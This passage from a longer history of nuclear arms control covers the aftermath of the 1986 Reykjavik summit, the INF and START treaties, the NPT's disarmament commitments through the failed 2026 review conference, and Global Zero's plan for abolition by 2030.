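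Reagan had wanted abolition for years, and Poindexter asked him to give up only the date, which helps explain why he agreed so quickly. War on the Rocks, an online journal of security policy, cites minutes of a December 1984 meeting that give Reagan's goal as "the total elimination of nuclear weapons". He also had nobody to turn to for a different opinion. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom the Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes, writes that no one in the administration "whose opinion counted" shared Reagan's enthusiasm for abolition.

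### Gorbachev's concession on testing

In Moscow, Gorbachev treated the summit as a success he could build on. Notes of that autumn's Politburo meetings, published by Savranskaya and Blanton, record him telling his colleagues on 14 October that Reagan had shown "a caveman outlook", but that the summit had raised the struggle for a complete ban on nuclear weapons to a higher level. By 22 October, when the Politburo met to discuss Washington's expulsion of Soviet diplomats, its members could see the Americans retreating from what the two leaders had discussed, and they decided to hold Reagan to it.

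On 30 October Gorbachev and Shevardnadze discussed a new position on SDI, under which the Soviet Union would accept tests in the air and at ranges on the ground, "but not in space". Gromyko, who had opposed Baruch at the United Nations forty years earlier, considered this a serious concession. Gorbachev had not yet decided when to reveal it. He complained that the Americans were "perverting and revising Reykjavik".

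Gorbachev's new position would have allowed American engineers to work on SDI outside the laboratory, but it still prohibited tests in space, a ban that Reagan had refused at the summit. Savranskaya and Blanton write that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula for SDI research, which is probably too strong. Reagan wrote in his diary, as Christopher Klein quotes it, that Gorbachev "wanted language that would have killed SDI". Reagan might have accepted a narrower restriction that allowed most of the planned tests, though his advisers would certainly have argued against it.

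The concession came two weeks after Reagan withdrew the larger offer by agreeing to stop discussing eliminating all nuclear weapons within ten years. Even a full Soviet concession on SDI would therefore have revived only the written proposal on ballistic missiles. When Shevardnadze met Shultz in Vienna in early November with new proposals about what the ABM Treaty allowed, Shultz refused to discuss them.

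### NSDD 250 and the Joint Chiefs

On 3 November Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 250 (NSDD 250), a fourteen-page order on how the government should follow up the summit. Robert Linhard, an NSC aide who had been at Reykjavik, wrote most of it. The text, reproduced in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 250*, restates the written American offer on ballistic missiles. Savranskaya and Blanton note that it leaves out what Reagan and Shultz had said in favour of abolishing nuclear weapons altogether.

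The directive therefore changed the government's account of the summit, but Linhard and Poindexter also wanted it to make the departments plan seriously for a world without ballistic missiles, which was still a radical goal. The Pentagon resisted even this. Poindexter told Reagan on 1 November that he had accommodated as many of the objections as he could without abandoning the president's positions, and would need to brief him on the rest.

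The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, soon told Poindexter that eliminating the missiles would require large increases in conventional military spending. Savranskaya and Blanton call the Chiefs' estimates huge and say the plan failed because the Chiefs opposed it. The Chiefs had an interest in keeping their missiles and enlarging their budgets, so their figures may have been too high. But Poindexter had himself argued for keeping some nuclear weapons because Western conventional forces were weak, so he could hardly tell the Chiefs that those forces did not matter. Congress would also have had to fund the additional forces, and on 4 November the Democrats, who already held the House, won control of the Senate.

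### Thatcher and "the second five years"

Thatcher kept pressing Washington after the October call. Her ambassador, Antony Acland, spoke to Shultz on 23 October, and *Your Meeting with Ambassador Acland*, a briefing Sommer prepared for Poindexter, shows that Acland was due to convey her view of Reykjavik again on the 28th. In London, M. A. Pakenham discussed in a Foreign Office memo, summarised in *Pages 101-113 from FCO 82-1724* (2023), the difficulty the elimination proposal posed for deterrence and for Trident, the American submarine missile that Britain had chosen for its own deterrent. He noted that Washington had not consulted its allies before making the October offer, and he suggested concentrating on areas where agreement was more likely, such as medium-range missiles.

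Thatcher flew to Washington in November and met Shultz for more than an hour at the British embassy on the 14th. He reported the conversation to Reagan that evening in *My Meeting with Prime Minister Thatcher* (State Department, 1986). She supported the president on SDI, on medium-range missiles and on halving strategic arms, provided that he insisted on strict verification and dealt with shorter-range missiles in Europe. But Shultz wrote that she "simply cannot accept" what she called "the second five years", the period in which the superpowers would eliminate their ballistic missiles.

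Thatcher opposed the proposal because she thought NATO would need ballistic missiles indefinitely and that eliminating them would weaken Western Europe's security. An American decision to give them up would also remove the rationale for Trident, and she expected Labour to win the coming British election as a result. She told Shultz that Reagan's proposal would "cause you to lose me and the British nation".

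In October Poindexter had told Reagan that the allies could probably support the fallback plan, the elimination of ballistic missiles, because the administration had consulted them about the idea in the summer and they had agreed. But he acknowledged in the same memo that nobody had considered doing it by 1996 at the time. Once the proposal had a deadline, Thatcher rejected it almost as firmly as she had rejected abolition. Her objections probably did not decide the matter alone, because Reagan's staff had given the same warning about conventional forces in February. But her objections made it much harder for anyone in Washington to present the second five years as alliance policy.

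### Iran-Contra

In the same month, the Iran-Contra affair threw the White House into crisis. The press reported that the administration had secretly sold arms to Iran, and officials then found that some of the proceeds had gone to the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Reagan's approval ratings fell sharply. Poindexter, who was deeply involved, resigned on 25 November, and his successor had no interest in the Reykjavik proposal.

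Savranskaya and Blanton treat the scandal as a main reason it was too late for a deal. It did weaken a president who would have had to overrule his own military and reassure his closest ally. But Poindexter's departure mattered less for abolition, which he had talked Reagan out of in October, than for the elimination of ballistic missiles, a proposal he had defended against the Pentagon. By the end of the year nobody with much power in Washington was working seriously on either proposal.

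### What became treaties

Most of what Reagan and Gorbachev had settled before they reached SDI did become law. In early 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on a single package, so the two governments could agree on medium-range missiles without resolving their dispute over missile defence. On 8 December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the Gorbachev Foundation's *К 40летию встречи Михаила Горбачева и Рональда Рейгана в Рейкьявике* (2026).

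The treaty went further than the understanding at Reykjavik, which would have left 100 Soviet warheads in Asia. It was also the first agreement to eliminate an entire class of nuclear weapons. It required the parties to destroy missiles and launchers but let each country remove and keep the nuclear devices inside the warheads. Inspectors could therefore verify it without solving the hardest problem in Poindexter's memo, how to confirm that no warheads remained. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019.

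The cut in strategic arms took longer. At Reykjavik the two sides had worked out that halving them would mean limiting each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed in July 1991, set the same limits. Podvig (2026), in *Watching Reykjavik from Moscow*, also counts the end of nuclear testing and the test ban treaty of the 1990s among the summit's results, since the leaders had discussed testing there too. Podvig, who watched Gorbachev's press conference on television as a student in Moscow, now thinks the dispute that prevented an agreement in 1986 was "rather trivial".

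*Reagan, Gorbachev and Reykjavik (II)* (Krepon, 2014) argues that SDI faded because the summit led to deep cuts in missiles, which removed much of the reason for building an elaborate defence against them. Soviet scientists persuaded Gorbachev of this within a year, and he pursued the cuts partly to kill the programme. The Bush administration turned to interceptors based on land and at sea. If Krepon is right, Gorbachev could have signed in October 1986 and left SDI to Congress and the engineers, though neither leader could have known this at the time.

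### A lost chance, or a proposal that could not survive

Savranskaya and Blanton regard Reykjavik as a missed opportunity. They think that if Gorbachev had accepted Reagan's offer to share missile defences, the American military and foreign policy establishment would have been furious, but public support in the United States, the Soviet Union and Europe would have been overwhelming. Washington would then have been under pressure to deliver.

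A signature would have made some difference. Poindexter could ask Reagan to back away from the proposal because the president had endorsed it only verbally. If Reagan had signed even a short text, his staff could not have removed it by editing the notes of a telephone call, and Thatcher would have had to oppose a published commitment. The main objection to zero also weakened much sooner than anyone expected. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance in Eastern Europe, dissolved in 1991, and the Soviet Union followed that December, so the armies that Poindexter and Thatcher had feared were gone well before the 1996 deadline.

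The evidence from the ten weeks after the summit still favours the more sceptical reading. A treaty needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and senators would have heard the Joint Chiefs testify about the cost of replacing the missiles and the British prime minister warn that the plan endangered Europe. Those objections were to eliminating ballistic missiles alone. Abolishing all nuclear weapons would have faced the same opponents, cost more and raised a verification problem that nobody had begun to solve. When the Soviet threat to Western Europe disappeared, neither Washington nor Moscow revived the ten-year plan, which suggests that conventional forces had never been the only reason for keeping nuclear weapons.

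It is harder to judge how much credit the talk of abolition deserves for the cuts that followed. Reagan had already offered both of the main cuts in February, so neither idea came from Reykjavik. But a series of Soviet concessions at the summit made those offers negotiable. Gorbachev made them in pursuit of a much larger goal, and might well have held some back if he had gone to Iceland only to bargain over limits. Von Hippel (2026), in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, describes the result as the sudden end of an "insane" buildup, followed by deep reductions.

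Neither the INF Treaty nor START I set a date for eliminating nuclear weapons. Article VI of the NPT remained both governments' legal commitment to disarm.

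## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise to disarm, 1995 to 2026

### The 1995 extension

Article X of the NPT required the parties to meet 25 years after the treaty entered into force and decide, by majority, whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period or periods. This gave the non-nuclear-weapon states some leverage over Article VI. If they renewed the treaty for, say, ten years, the nuclear-weapon states would have to show some progress on disarmament when that period ended.

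The non-nuclear-weapon states gave up this leverage at a conference in New York in 1995. According to *ACRONYM Report No.7* (1995), by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, 175 of the 178 parties attended, and on 11 May they extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. Each party kept the right to withdraw on three months' notice, but threatening to withdraw is much riskier than threatening not to renew, because a state that leaves invites the suspicion that it wants a bomb.

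In return they received several promises. *Materials from Previous Review Conferences* (2026), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reprints most of them. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala, proposed the extension together with two other decisions. One strengthened the reviews, with preparatory meetings in each of the three years before a conference. The other set out principles and objectives, including a treaty by 1996 to ban nuclear tests, an early agreement to ban the production of fissile material (the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that weapons need), and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons.

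The United States, Britain and Russia also sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Rauf (2026), a former delegate to the treaty's conferences, writes in the commentary *The Bomb Wins Again* that this resolution helped persuade the Arab states to accept the extension. The Acronym Institute notes that shortly before the conference, each of the five nuclear-weapon states had issued assurances about not using nuclear weapons against states without them.

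The exchange was unequal because the extension was legally binding and permanent, whereas the accompanying promises on disarmament were only political commitments. The extension did not depend on the nuclear-weapon states keeping them. But the non-nuclear-weapon states had good reason to want a permanent treaty, since it also kept their neighbours from acquiring the bomb. The promises also looked more credible in 1995 than they do now, because the American and Russian arsenals were shrinking fast.

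### Two readings of Article VI

A year later the International Court of Justice (1996) gave an advisory opinion that dealt with Article VI. The UN General Assembly had asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was lawful, and 28 states submitted written statements. The fourteen judges split evenly on the hardest part, so the president cast the deciding vote. The Court held that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but that it could not say whether their use would be unlawful if a state's survival was at stake.

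The judges then took up disarmament, which the Assembly had not asked about. They reasoned that continuing disagreement over the legal status of such deadly weapons would damage international law, and that complete nuclear disarmament was the best way to end the disagreement. They found unanimously that states have a duty to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and to bring those negotiations to a conclusion.

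Lawyers distinguish an obligation of conduct, which requires a state to try, from an obligation of result, which requires it to succeed. The judges wrote that Article VI goes beyond conduct and obliges the parties to achieve "a precise result", nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, by negotiating in good faith. On this reading, a nuclear-weapon state that attends talks for decades but keeps its arsenal has not done what it promised. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, adds that the duty is unconditional. As Rauf summarises its argument, when the non-nuclear-weapon states gave up the bomb, they did not agree that the great powers could wait to disarm until they felt secure enough.

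On the narrower reading, Article VI requires states to negotiate when conditions allow. Its supporters can point out that the article commits the parties "to pursue negotiations" and does not mention concluding them. The treaty's preamble and the principles of 1995 both link disarmament to the easing of international tension, and in 2000 the parties agreed that steps towards disarmament should preserve "undiminished security for all". The Court's opinion is also advisory and binds no one. At the 2026 review conference, Britain and France argued similarly that Russian aggression and the spread of nuclear weapons were the main problems. The American delegate said in closing that the NPT was "not the nuclear disarmament treaty".

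The Court's reading probably has the better legal support. Article VI does not make the duty to negotiate depend on international conditions, although it sets no date and no state can conclude a disarmament treaty alone. A government that enlarges its arsenal also helps create the tension it then cites as a reason to wait. Even on the narrower reading, the nuclear-weapon states would struggle to show that they comply today, because none of them is negotiating disarmament. However, each can point to an offer that another refused. The United States has proposed talks that include China, and Russia has proposed keeping the expired New START limits for another year.

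The choice between the readings has made little practical difference, because no court has ruled on whether any of the five has complied. The Marshall Islands sued Britain over Article VI in 2014, but the International Court of Justice dismissed the case two years later without deciding whether Britain had complied.

### The commitments of 2000 and 2010

At the 2000 review conference, the parties agreed by consensus on 13 "practical steps" to implement Article VI. The most important was an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals completely. In 1995 they had called elimination only an "ultimate goal". Other steps dealt with nuclear testing, fissile material, short-range weapons, openness about arsenals, and the technology to verify disarmament.

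One of the 13 steps collapsed within two years. It called for the United States and Russia to preserve the ABM Treaty, bring the further arms cuts in START II into force, and conclude START III. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, START II never took effect, and the two governments never concluded START III. The 2005 review conference ended without an agreed outcome.

In 2010 the parties agreed on a 64-point action plan, whose first 22 points concerned disarmament. The nuclear-weapon states repeated their unequivocal undertaking and committed to further efforts "to reduce and ultimately eliminate" all types of nuclear weapons, including those in storage. The wording was softer on the details. The plan "called upon" them to engage on matters such as faster reductions and the alert status of their forces, and asked them to report on this in 2014, but it set no date for any reduction.

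The conference's final document records that a majority of countries thought the last phase of disarmament should have "specified timelines". But that statement is in a review of the treaty that the conference's president issued on his own responsibility, and the agreed action plan contains nothing like it. The plan did express deep concern at the humanitarian consequences of any nuclear use, a theme that some governments soon took up in separate conferences outside the NPT.

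### What became of three promises

Three of the commitments show how the wording developed over fifteen years.

| Commitment | 1995 | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty | Finish negotiating by 1996 | Ratify "without delay and without conditions" | Nuclear-weapon states to ratify "with all expediency" |
| Ban on producing fissile material for weapons | Start talks immediately, conclude early | Start immediately, conclude within five years | Start immediately |
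| Role of nuclear weapons | No specific commitment | "A diminishing role" in security policies | Diminish it further in all doctrines and policies |

Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in 1996, on time. But it can't enter into force until all 44 listed states have ratified it, so any one of them can hold it up. Nine ratifications were missing in 2010, and the number is the same now because Indonesia has since ratified but Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The other eight holdouts are the United States, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea, Egypt and Iran. Of the five governments that undertook in 2010 to ratify "with all expediency", only Britain and France are full parties today.

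The test ban has been more successful in practice than in law. Only North Korea has conducted a declared nuclear test since 1998, and a worldwide network of monitoring stations operates provisionally. The United States now accuses China of conducting a prohibited test in 2020, which China denies. Rauf also cites reports that the United States may stop funding the monitoring organisation and is considering new explosive tests in Nevada.

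Talks on a fissile material ban have never properly begun. The parties assigned them to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that needs consensus even to adopt a programme of work. The conference set up a committee for the talks in 1998 and agreed on a programme in 2009, but neither led to sustained negotiations. Pakistan has been the most persistent objector, because a ban on new production would leave India with a larger stock. Some nuclear-weapon states have declared voluntary moratoriums on production for weapons. Rauf reports that the United States plans to resume making highly enriched uranium by 2030 and that China has restarted separating plutonium. Both materials are also used as naval and reactor fuel, so this does not prove that either country is producing them for new warheads.

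The role of nuclear weapons is harder to measure. In 2010 the parties welcomed announcements by some nuclear-weapon states that they had reduced it. That role has since grown. Russia has made nuclear threats against European members of NATO, and allies of the United States are seeking more nuclear protection. China still promises not to use nuclear weapons first, but it is expanding its arsenal quickly.

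The nuclear-weapon states are more responsible for some of the three failures than for others. Pakistan never joined the NPT or made these promises, and even if the United States and China had ratified the CTBT promptly, it would still have needed ratification by several other countries to enter into force. But each of the five could have reduced the role of nuclear weapons in its own doctrine without any other country's agreement.

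### The consensus rule and three failed conferences

Review conferences do not formally require unanimity. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) reprints the draft rules for 2026, under which delegates are to exhaust all efforts at consensus before voting on a matter of substance. If such a matter still comes up for a vote, the president must postpone the vote for 48 hours while talks continue. After that, two-thirds of those voting can decide, if they include a majority of the states taking part.

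The non-nuclear-weapon states have more than enough votes to outvote the nuclear-weapon states, but they have kept to consensus, presumably because a promise to disarm would mean little if the governments that had to carry it out had voted against it. As a result, any party can block an agreed outcome, even over an issue that has little to do with disarmament.

*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that three review conferences in a row failed to agree on a final document. In 2015 the United States blocked the final document over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, the subject of the 1995 resolution. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

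The dispute in May 2026 was about Iran. In June 2025, the United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear sites that were under international inspection, and they attacked Iran again in early 2026. Paragraph 15 of the last draft stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on keeping this language. Iran rejected it and also objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward for adoption.

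The American delegate said that his government had been ready to accept the draft and that Iran had held the other parties "hostage", according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Rauf thinks Iran was only the immediate cause of the failure. The history of the draft supports him, because by the last day the disarmament section contained little that the nuclear-weapon states could still object to.

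### What negotiators cut in 2026

The draft shrank from 13 pages to eight over the four weeks. The five nuclear-weapon states quarrelled in public about one another's arsenals, but Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together "to methodically eliminate" specific disarmament commitments. Rauf compared the last versions paragraph by paragraph, and the United Nations published a comparison of the first draft with the fourth revision.

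| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency of disarmament | Stated | Deleted |
| Indefinite extension of the treaty | Does not mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons | Deleted |
| Commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010 | Reaffirmed | "Recalled" |
| Humanitarian consequences | Of the use of nuclear weapons | Of nuclear war |
| Nuclear sharing and extended deterrence | Acknowledged as a subject of continuing discussion | Deleted |
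| Discussions with nuclear-weapon states about their openness | In plenary session | In private |

According to the United Nations, negotiators also removed or weakened passages on no first use, a successor to New START, the modernisation and expansion of arsenals, moratoriums on fissile material, and legally binding assurances to non-nuclear-weapon states. The drafters instead gave more space to crisis communications, contacts between armed forces and other ways of reducing the risk of war. The final draft called for "constructive dialogue" among the nuclear-weapon states, which "could facilitate future arms control discussions".

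Russia pressed for some of the cuts. According to Rauf, it wanted "ultimate and complete elimination" instead of "total elimination", which would have made the goal sound more distant. Supporters of the CTBT, however, defeated an American attempt to remove language supporting the treaty, although Rauf writes that a passage recognising the norm against testing was dropped. The draft was also the first at a review conference to mention the human and environmental damage from nuclear tests, according to IPS's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife* (2026).

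This text would have committed the parties to less than they agreed in 2010, so its failure at least spared the non-nuclear-weapon states from endorsing a weaker version of promises they had already received. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, stressed afterwards that the treaty's legal obligations remain in force. She also warned the nuclear-weapon states against assuming that others will keep their own commitments regardless.

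That warning would carry more weight if the treaty still came up for renewal. Since 1995 the non-nuclear-weapon states have been able to protest, refuse a final document or leave, and they have mostly protested. A fixed term might not have changed this, because letting the treaty lapse would have endangered them as well. But the nuclear-weapon states would have needed their votes at each renewal. The parties will hold their next review conference in 2031, more than twenty years after they last agreed on an outcome.

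### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen for the first three-way summit of the leaders of the United States, China and Russia, which together hold about 91 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their joint declaration. Its four short points include ones on the United Nations, fuel supplies and international courts.

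The nuclear point consists of two sentences. In the first, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula Reagan and Gorbachev had adopted at Geneva in 1985, as the journalist Ozimek notes. In the second, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no timetable and announced no reductions. The declaration does not mention Article VI or disarmament.

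The leaders' remarks around the meeting were more ambitious than the declaration. Trump described the three countries as "uniquely positioned" to reduce the world's stockpiles, and Xi called for a complete prohibition and the destruction of nuclear weapons, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. But China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs, and nothing in the declaration suggests a change in its position. Putin acknowledged at a news conference that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

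The promised dialogue could still be useful, since talks about risk might lead to talks about limits. All five nuclear-weapon states first met to discuss confidence-building in 2009, but a forum for only the three with the largest arsenals would be new. But dialogue alone would not satisfy either reading of Article VI. Mexico had made the same objection at the review conference in May, arguing that calls for dialogue among nuclear-armed states are not disarmament measures.

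## Global Zero and the attempt to reach zero by 2030

### Four former officials return to Reykjavik

At the NPT conferences, the pressure to disarm came mainly from governments without nuclear weapons. Four Americans who had spent much of their careers managing nuclear deterrence joined the call in January 2007. *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2007), their article in the Wall Street Journal, urged the United States to lead a worldwide effort towards abolition. George Shultz had been at Reykjavik as Reagan's secretary of state. He wrote the article with William Perry, a former defence secretary, Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, and Sam Nunn, a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. The disarmament campaigner Krieger (2007), in *Four Cold Warriors' plea for a nuclear-free world*, was more amazed by who made the proposal than by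 the proposal itself.

The article came out of a conference at Stanford's Hoover Institution, where Shultz and the physicist Sidney Drell had gathered former officials to reconsider Reykjavik. Max Kampelman and Jack Matlock, who had wished the summit had lasted longer, endorsed the article. The four men argued for abolition on different grounds from Reagan's. They thought deterrence had been essential during the Cold War but was becoming "increasingly hazardous and decreasingly effective". North Korea had just tested a bomb, Iran was enriching uranium, and terrorists, who would not fear retaliation, might obtain a weapon. New nuclear states would also lack the safeguards against accidents and unauthorised launches that Washington and Moscow had built over decades.

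They proposed eight steps, including longer warning times, substantial cuts in every arsenal, ratification of the test ban, tighter security for nuclear materials and an end to producing those materials for weapons. They set no date for zero and did not explain how states would get from small arsenals to none. Most of the steps would make sense even if states meant to keep their nuclear weapons, so a government could support the article without accepting abolition. A year later, in *Toward a Nuclear-Free World*, Shultz, Perry and colleagues (2008) cited support from Gorbachev and the former British foreign secretary Margaret Beckett.

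### Paris and Prague

Global Zero added a deadline to the call for abolition. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who had become an expert on nuclear command, and Matt Brown, a former state politician from Rhode Island, founded the campaign. They launched it in Paris on 9 December 2008 with 100 political, military, business and civic leaders, who signed a declaration calling for a binding agreement to eliminate all nuclear weapons by a fixed date. The founders then hoped to reach zero within 25 years, according to Scientific American's *No nukes*. The Nation's *Zero Nukes* recalled that the mainstream press had derided the magazine's call for abolition eleven years earlier.

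At its launch, Global Zero (2008) released a poll of 21 countries by researchers at the University of Maryland. On average, 76 per cent of respondents favoured an agreement to eliminate nuclear weapons on a timetable, including 77 per cent in the United States, 69 per cent in Russia and 83 per cent in China. The question specified that all countries would be monitored, which is the hardest part of such an agreement to achieve. It also did not measure how much respondents cared about the issue. Sleight (2023), speaking at a memorial for Blair, recalled that most people did not share the leaders' urgency about "an issue that had mostly been forgotten by the public". The campaign responded with a documentary, *Countdown to Zero*, and eventually had more than 175 student chapters in 29 countries.

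Barack Obama took up the cause within weeks of becoming president. On 1 April 2009, he and Russian president Dmitry Medvedev committed their countries to seeking a nuclear-free world. In a joint statement, reprinted in the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, they declared that the era when their countries saw each other as enemies was "long over". Four days later, in *Remarks in Prague, Czech Republic*, Obama (2009), then 47, repeated the commitment but said the goal would take a long time to reach, "perhaps not in my lifetime".

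Obama promised a new strategic arms treaty with Russia by the end of the year. He also promised to pursue ratification of the test ban "immediately and aggressively", seek a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, and secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. His goal was abolition, but until then the United States would keep an effective arsenal to deter its enemies and protect its allies. It would also build missile defences in Europe as long as Iran remained a threat.

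The results were uneven. Obama held four international summits on nuclear security, in line with the Prague agenda's first aim, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2017) lists as preventing nuclear terrorism. But the Senate never voted on the test ban treaty during his presidency, and talks on fissile material did not begin.

### The Action Plan, phase by phase

The Global Zero Commission, a group of political and military figures from the United States, Russia and other countries, released its Action Plan on 29 June 2009. The commission timed the release for Obama and Medvedev's meeting in Moscow the following week, for which it had recommendations, according to the Ploughshares Fund's *Global Zero Announces Step-by-Step Process for Eliminating Nuclear Weapons* (2009). Common Dreams (2009) reported that the commission feared a chain reaction of proliferation in the Middle East, in which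 countries such as Saudi Arabia and Egypt would follow a new nuclear power in acquiring weapons.

In the first phase, from 2010 to 2013, Global Zero wanted the United States and Russia to agree to cut their arsenals to 1,000 warheads each by 2018. The limit would cover long-range and short-range weapons, whether deployed or in reserve. The other nuclear-armed states would not expand their programmes, and would draw up full internal inventories of warheads and materials and test ways of verifying that a warhead had been moved or dismantled.

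The second phase, from 2014 to 2018, would bring all the nuclear-armed states into one agreement. The United States and Russia would cut to 500 warheads each by 2021, provided that every other nuclear-armed state froze its arsenal until 2018 and then made proportional cuts until 2021. Inspectors would audit warheads, materials and delivery vehicles, and could visit sites without notice. Countries would also accept inspection of their whole civil nuclear industry, from uranium mines to reactors, because the same enrichment plants can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

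Governments would negotiate and ratify the final accord from 2019 to 2023. Each nuclear-armed state would halve its 2021 arsenal by 2025, leaving the United States and Russia with at most 250 warheads each, and then dismantle the rest by 2030.

The plan included the other nuclear powers, for which Reagan and Gorbachev had no timetable at Reykjavik. Neither Washington nor Moscow would have to go below 1,000 warheads while China or Pakistan kept building. But this protection also gave several governments a veto. The second agreement could not take effect until every nuclear-armed state had ratified it, and the final accord needed ratification by the wider group of "nuclear capable" countries, again without exception. The test-ban treaty has a similar rule and is still not in force thirty years after negotiators finished it.

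The commission acknowledged that before ratifying the final accord, governments would ask whether zero served their national interests at that time. It showed how states could disarm, but explained much less about why a state such as Pakistan, which relies on nuclear weapons to offset India's larger army, would want to.

### Why past speed did not predict the last thousand

To show that 2030 was realistic, the commission pointed out that the United States and Russia had retired and destroyed more than 40,000 warheads between 1989 and 2009. Its plan required destroying only a little over 20,000 in the next two decades.

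The 2030 deadline was reasonable in terms of industrial capacity. In 2009 the United States was dismantling about 350 warheads a year and Russia about 450. At that combined rate, dismantling 20,000 warheads would have taken 25 years, missing the deadline by only a few years. The commission wanted both countries to return to their historical averages of 1,000 and 1,500 a year, which would have cut the time to eight years.

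The comparison was much weaker as a forecast of what governments would agree to. After the Cold War, Washington and Moscow had far more warheads than their war plans required. Many were short-range weapons for a land war in Europe that neither side still expected, and destroying them did little to weaken deterrence. A government's second-strike capability depends on its last few hundred warheads. Britain, for instance, could give up its spare warheads, but at some point a further cut would end its continuous submarine patrols.

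The earlier dismantling also involved only two countries, and neither had to prove to the other that it had destroyed a particular warhead. The plan would have required such proof from nine countries, including Israel, which does not confirm that it has an arsenal. UNODA notes that the annual reduction in world stockpiles has since "decreased significantly".

The commission also calculated that previous major nuclear arms agreements had taken an average of four years to negotiate and sign. But that average leaves out agreements that governments never reached, such as a ban on producing fissile material. It also leaves out the time needed for ratification, which the plan expected governments to complete in the same phase as the negotiations.

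### The critics and the replies

Harold Brown, a former defence secretary, and John Deutch, a former director of the CIA, had answered Shultz and his co-authors in the Wall Street Journal in November 2007. They thought that even aspiring to abolition was counterproductive. They argued that a government seeking nuclear weapons believes the weapons will make it safer, and that an American promise to disarm in the distant future will not change its mind.

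The reply in the 2007 article, and later in Obama's Prague speech, was mainly about other governments, whose cooperation the United States needs for inspections and sanctions. Shultz and colleagues had written that practical measures would not seem fair or urgent without the larger goal. North Korea's behaviour supports Brown and Deutch on the most determined states. It launched a long-range rocket on the morning of the speech and tested its second bomb seven weeks later. Two events in 2010 give the reply some support. The NPT parties agreed on their action plan, and the Security Council tightened sanctions on Iran with Russian and Chinese votes. It is hard to say how much either owed to Obama's commitment.

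Richard Perle, who in 1986 had opposed even discussing a reply to Gorbachev's plan, and Senator Jon Kyl wrote in June 2009 that the pursuit of zero was distracting Washington from an ageing arsenal. George Shultz and his colleagues, who had called for abolition in a 2007 article, partly agreed. Their January 2010 article, "How to Protect our Nuclear Deterrent", supported more money for the weapons laboratories. They thought a reliable arsenal was compatible with eventual abolition, because cuts would be safer if the United States trusted the weapons it still had. This position made the case for abolition more acceptable to conservatives, but also gave them a strong argument for new spending.

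The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that a world without nuclear weapons would be stable, because in a crisis disarmed states might race to rebuild them. The Action Plan called for continuous monitoring and enforcement but did not explain who would enforce the ban against a major power.

A rival commission, chaired by the former foreign ministers Gareth Evans of Australia and Yoriko Kawaguchi of Japan, objected to the timetable. Its December 2009 report, summarised in the United Nations' *Eliminating nuclear threats* (2010), proposed that the United States and Russia cut to 500 warheads each by 2025, but found no credible date for going from low numbers to zero. Global Zero could reply that a goal without a date had produced little under Article VI. Neither country got down to 500 warheads, the figure both commissions had proposed, so Global Zero's deadline for abolition was probably not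 what held governments back.

Jayantha Dhanapala, who had presided over the 1995 NPT conference, raised a friendlier objection at the campaign's second Paris summit in February 2010. In *Building an International Commitment to Global Zero*, Dhanapala (2010) observed that the plan referred to nuclear weapon countries and nuclear capable countries, while the vast majority of states were neither. He also warned that "the delicate gossamer of hope" was no substitute for achievement.

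### The timetable and the events

| Years | The Action Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | The United States and Russia agree to cut to 1,000 warheads each | April 2010: they sign New START. December 2010: the Senate approves it after Obama promises more money for the arsenal. June 2013: Obama offers further cuts and Russia declines. |
| 2014–2018 | All nuclear-armed states agree to freeze and cut; the first two reach 1,000 each | March 2014: Russia annexes Crimea. February 2018: the New START limits take full effect. |
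| 2019–2023 | Final accord; the first two reach 500 each by 2021 | August 2019: the INF Treaty ends. February 2021: New START gains five years. 2021: researchers find large new missile silo fields in China. February 2022: Russia invades Ukraine. February 2023: Russia suspends its participation in New START. |
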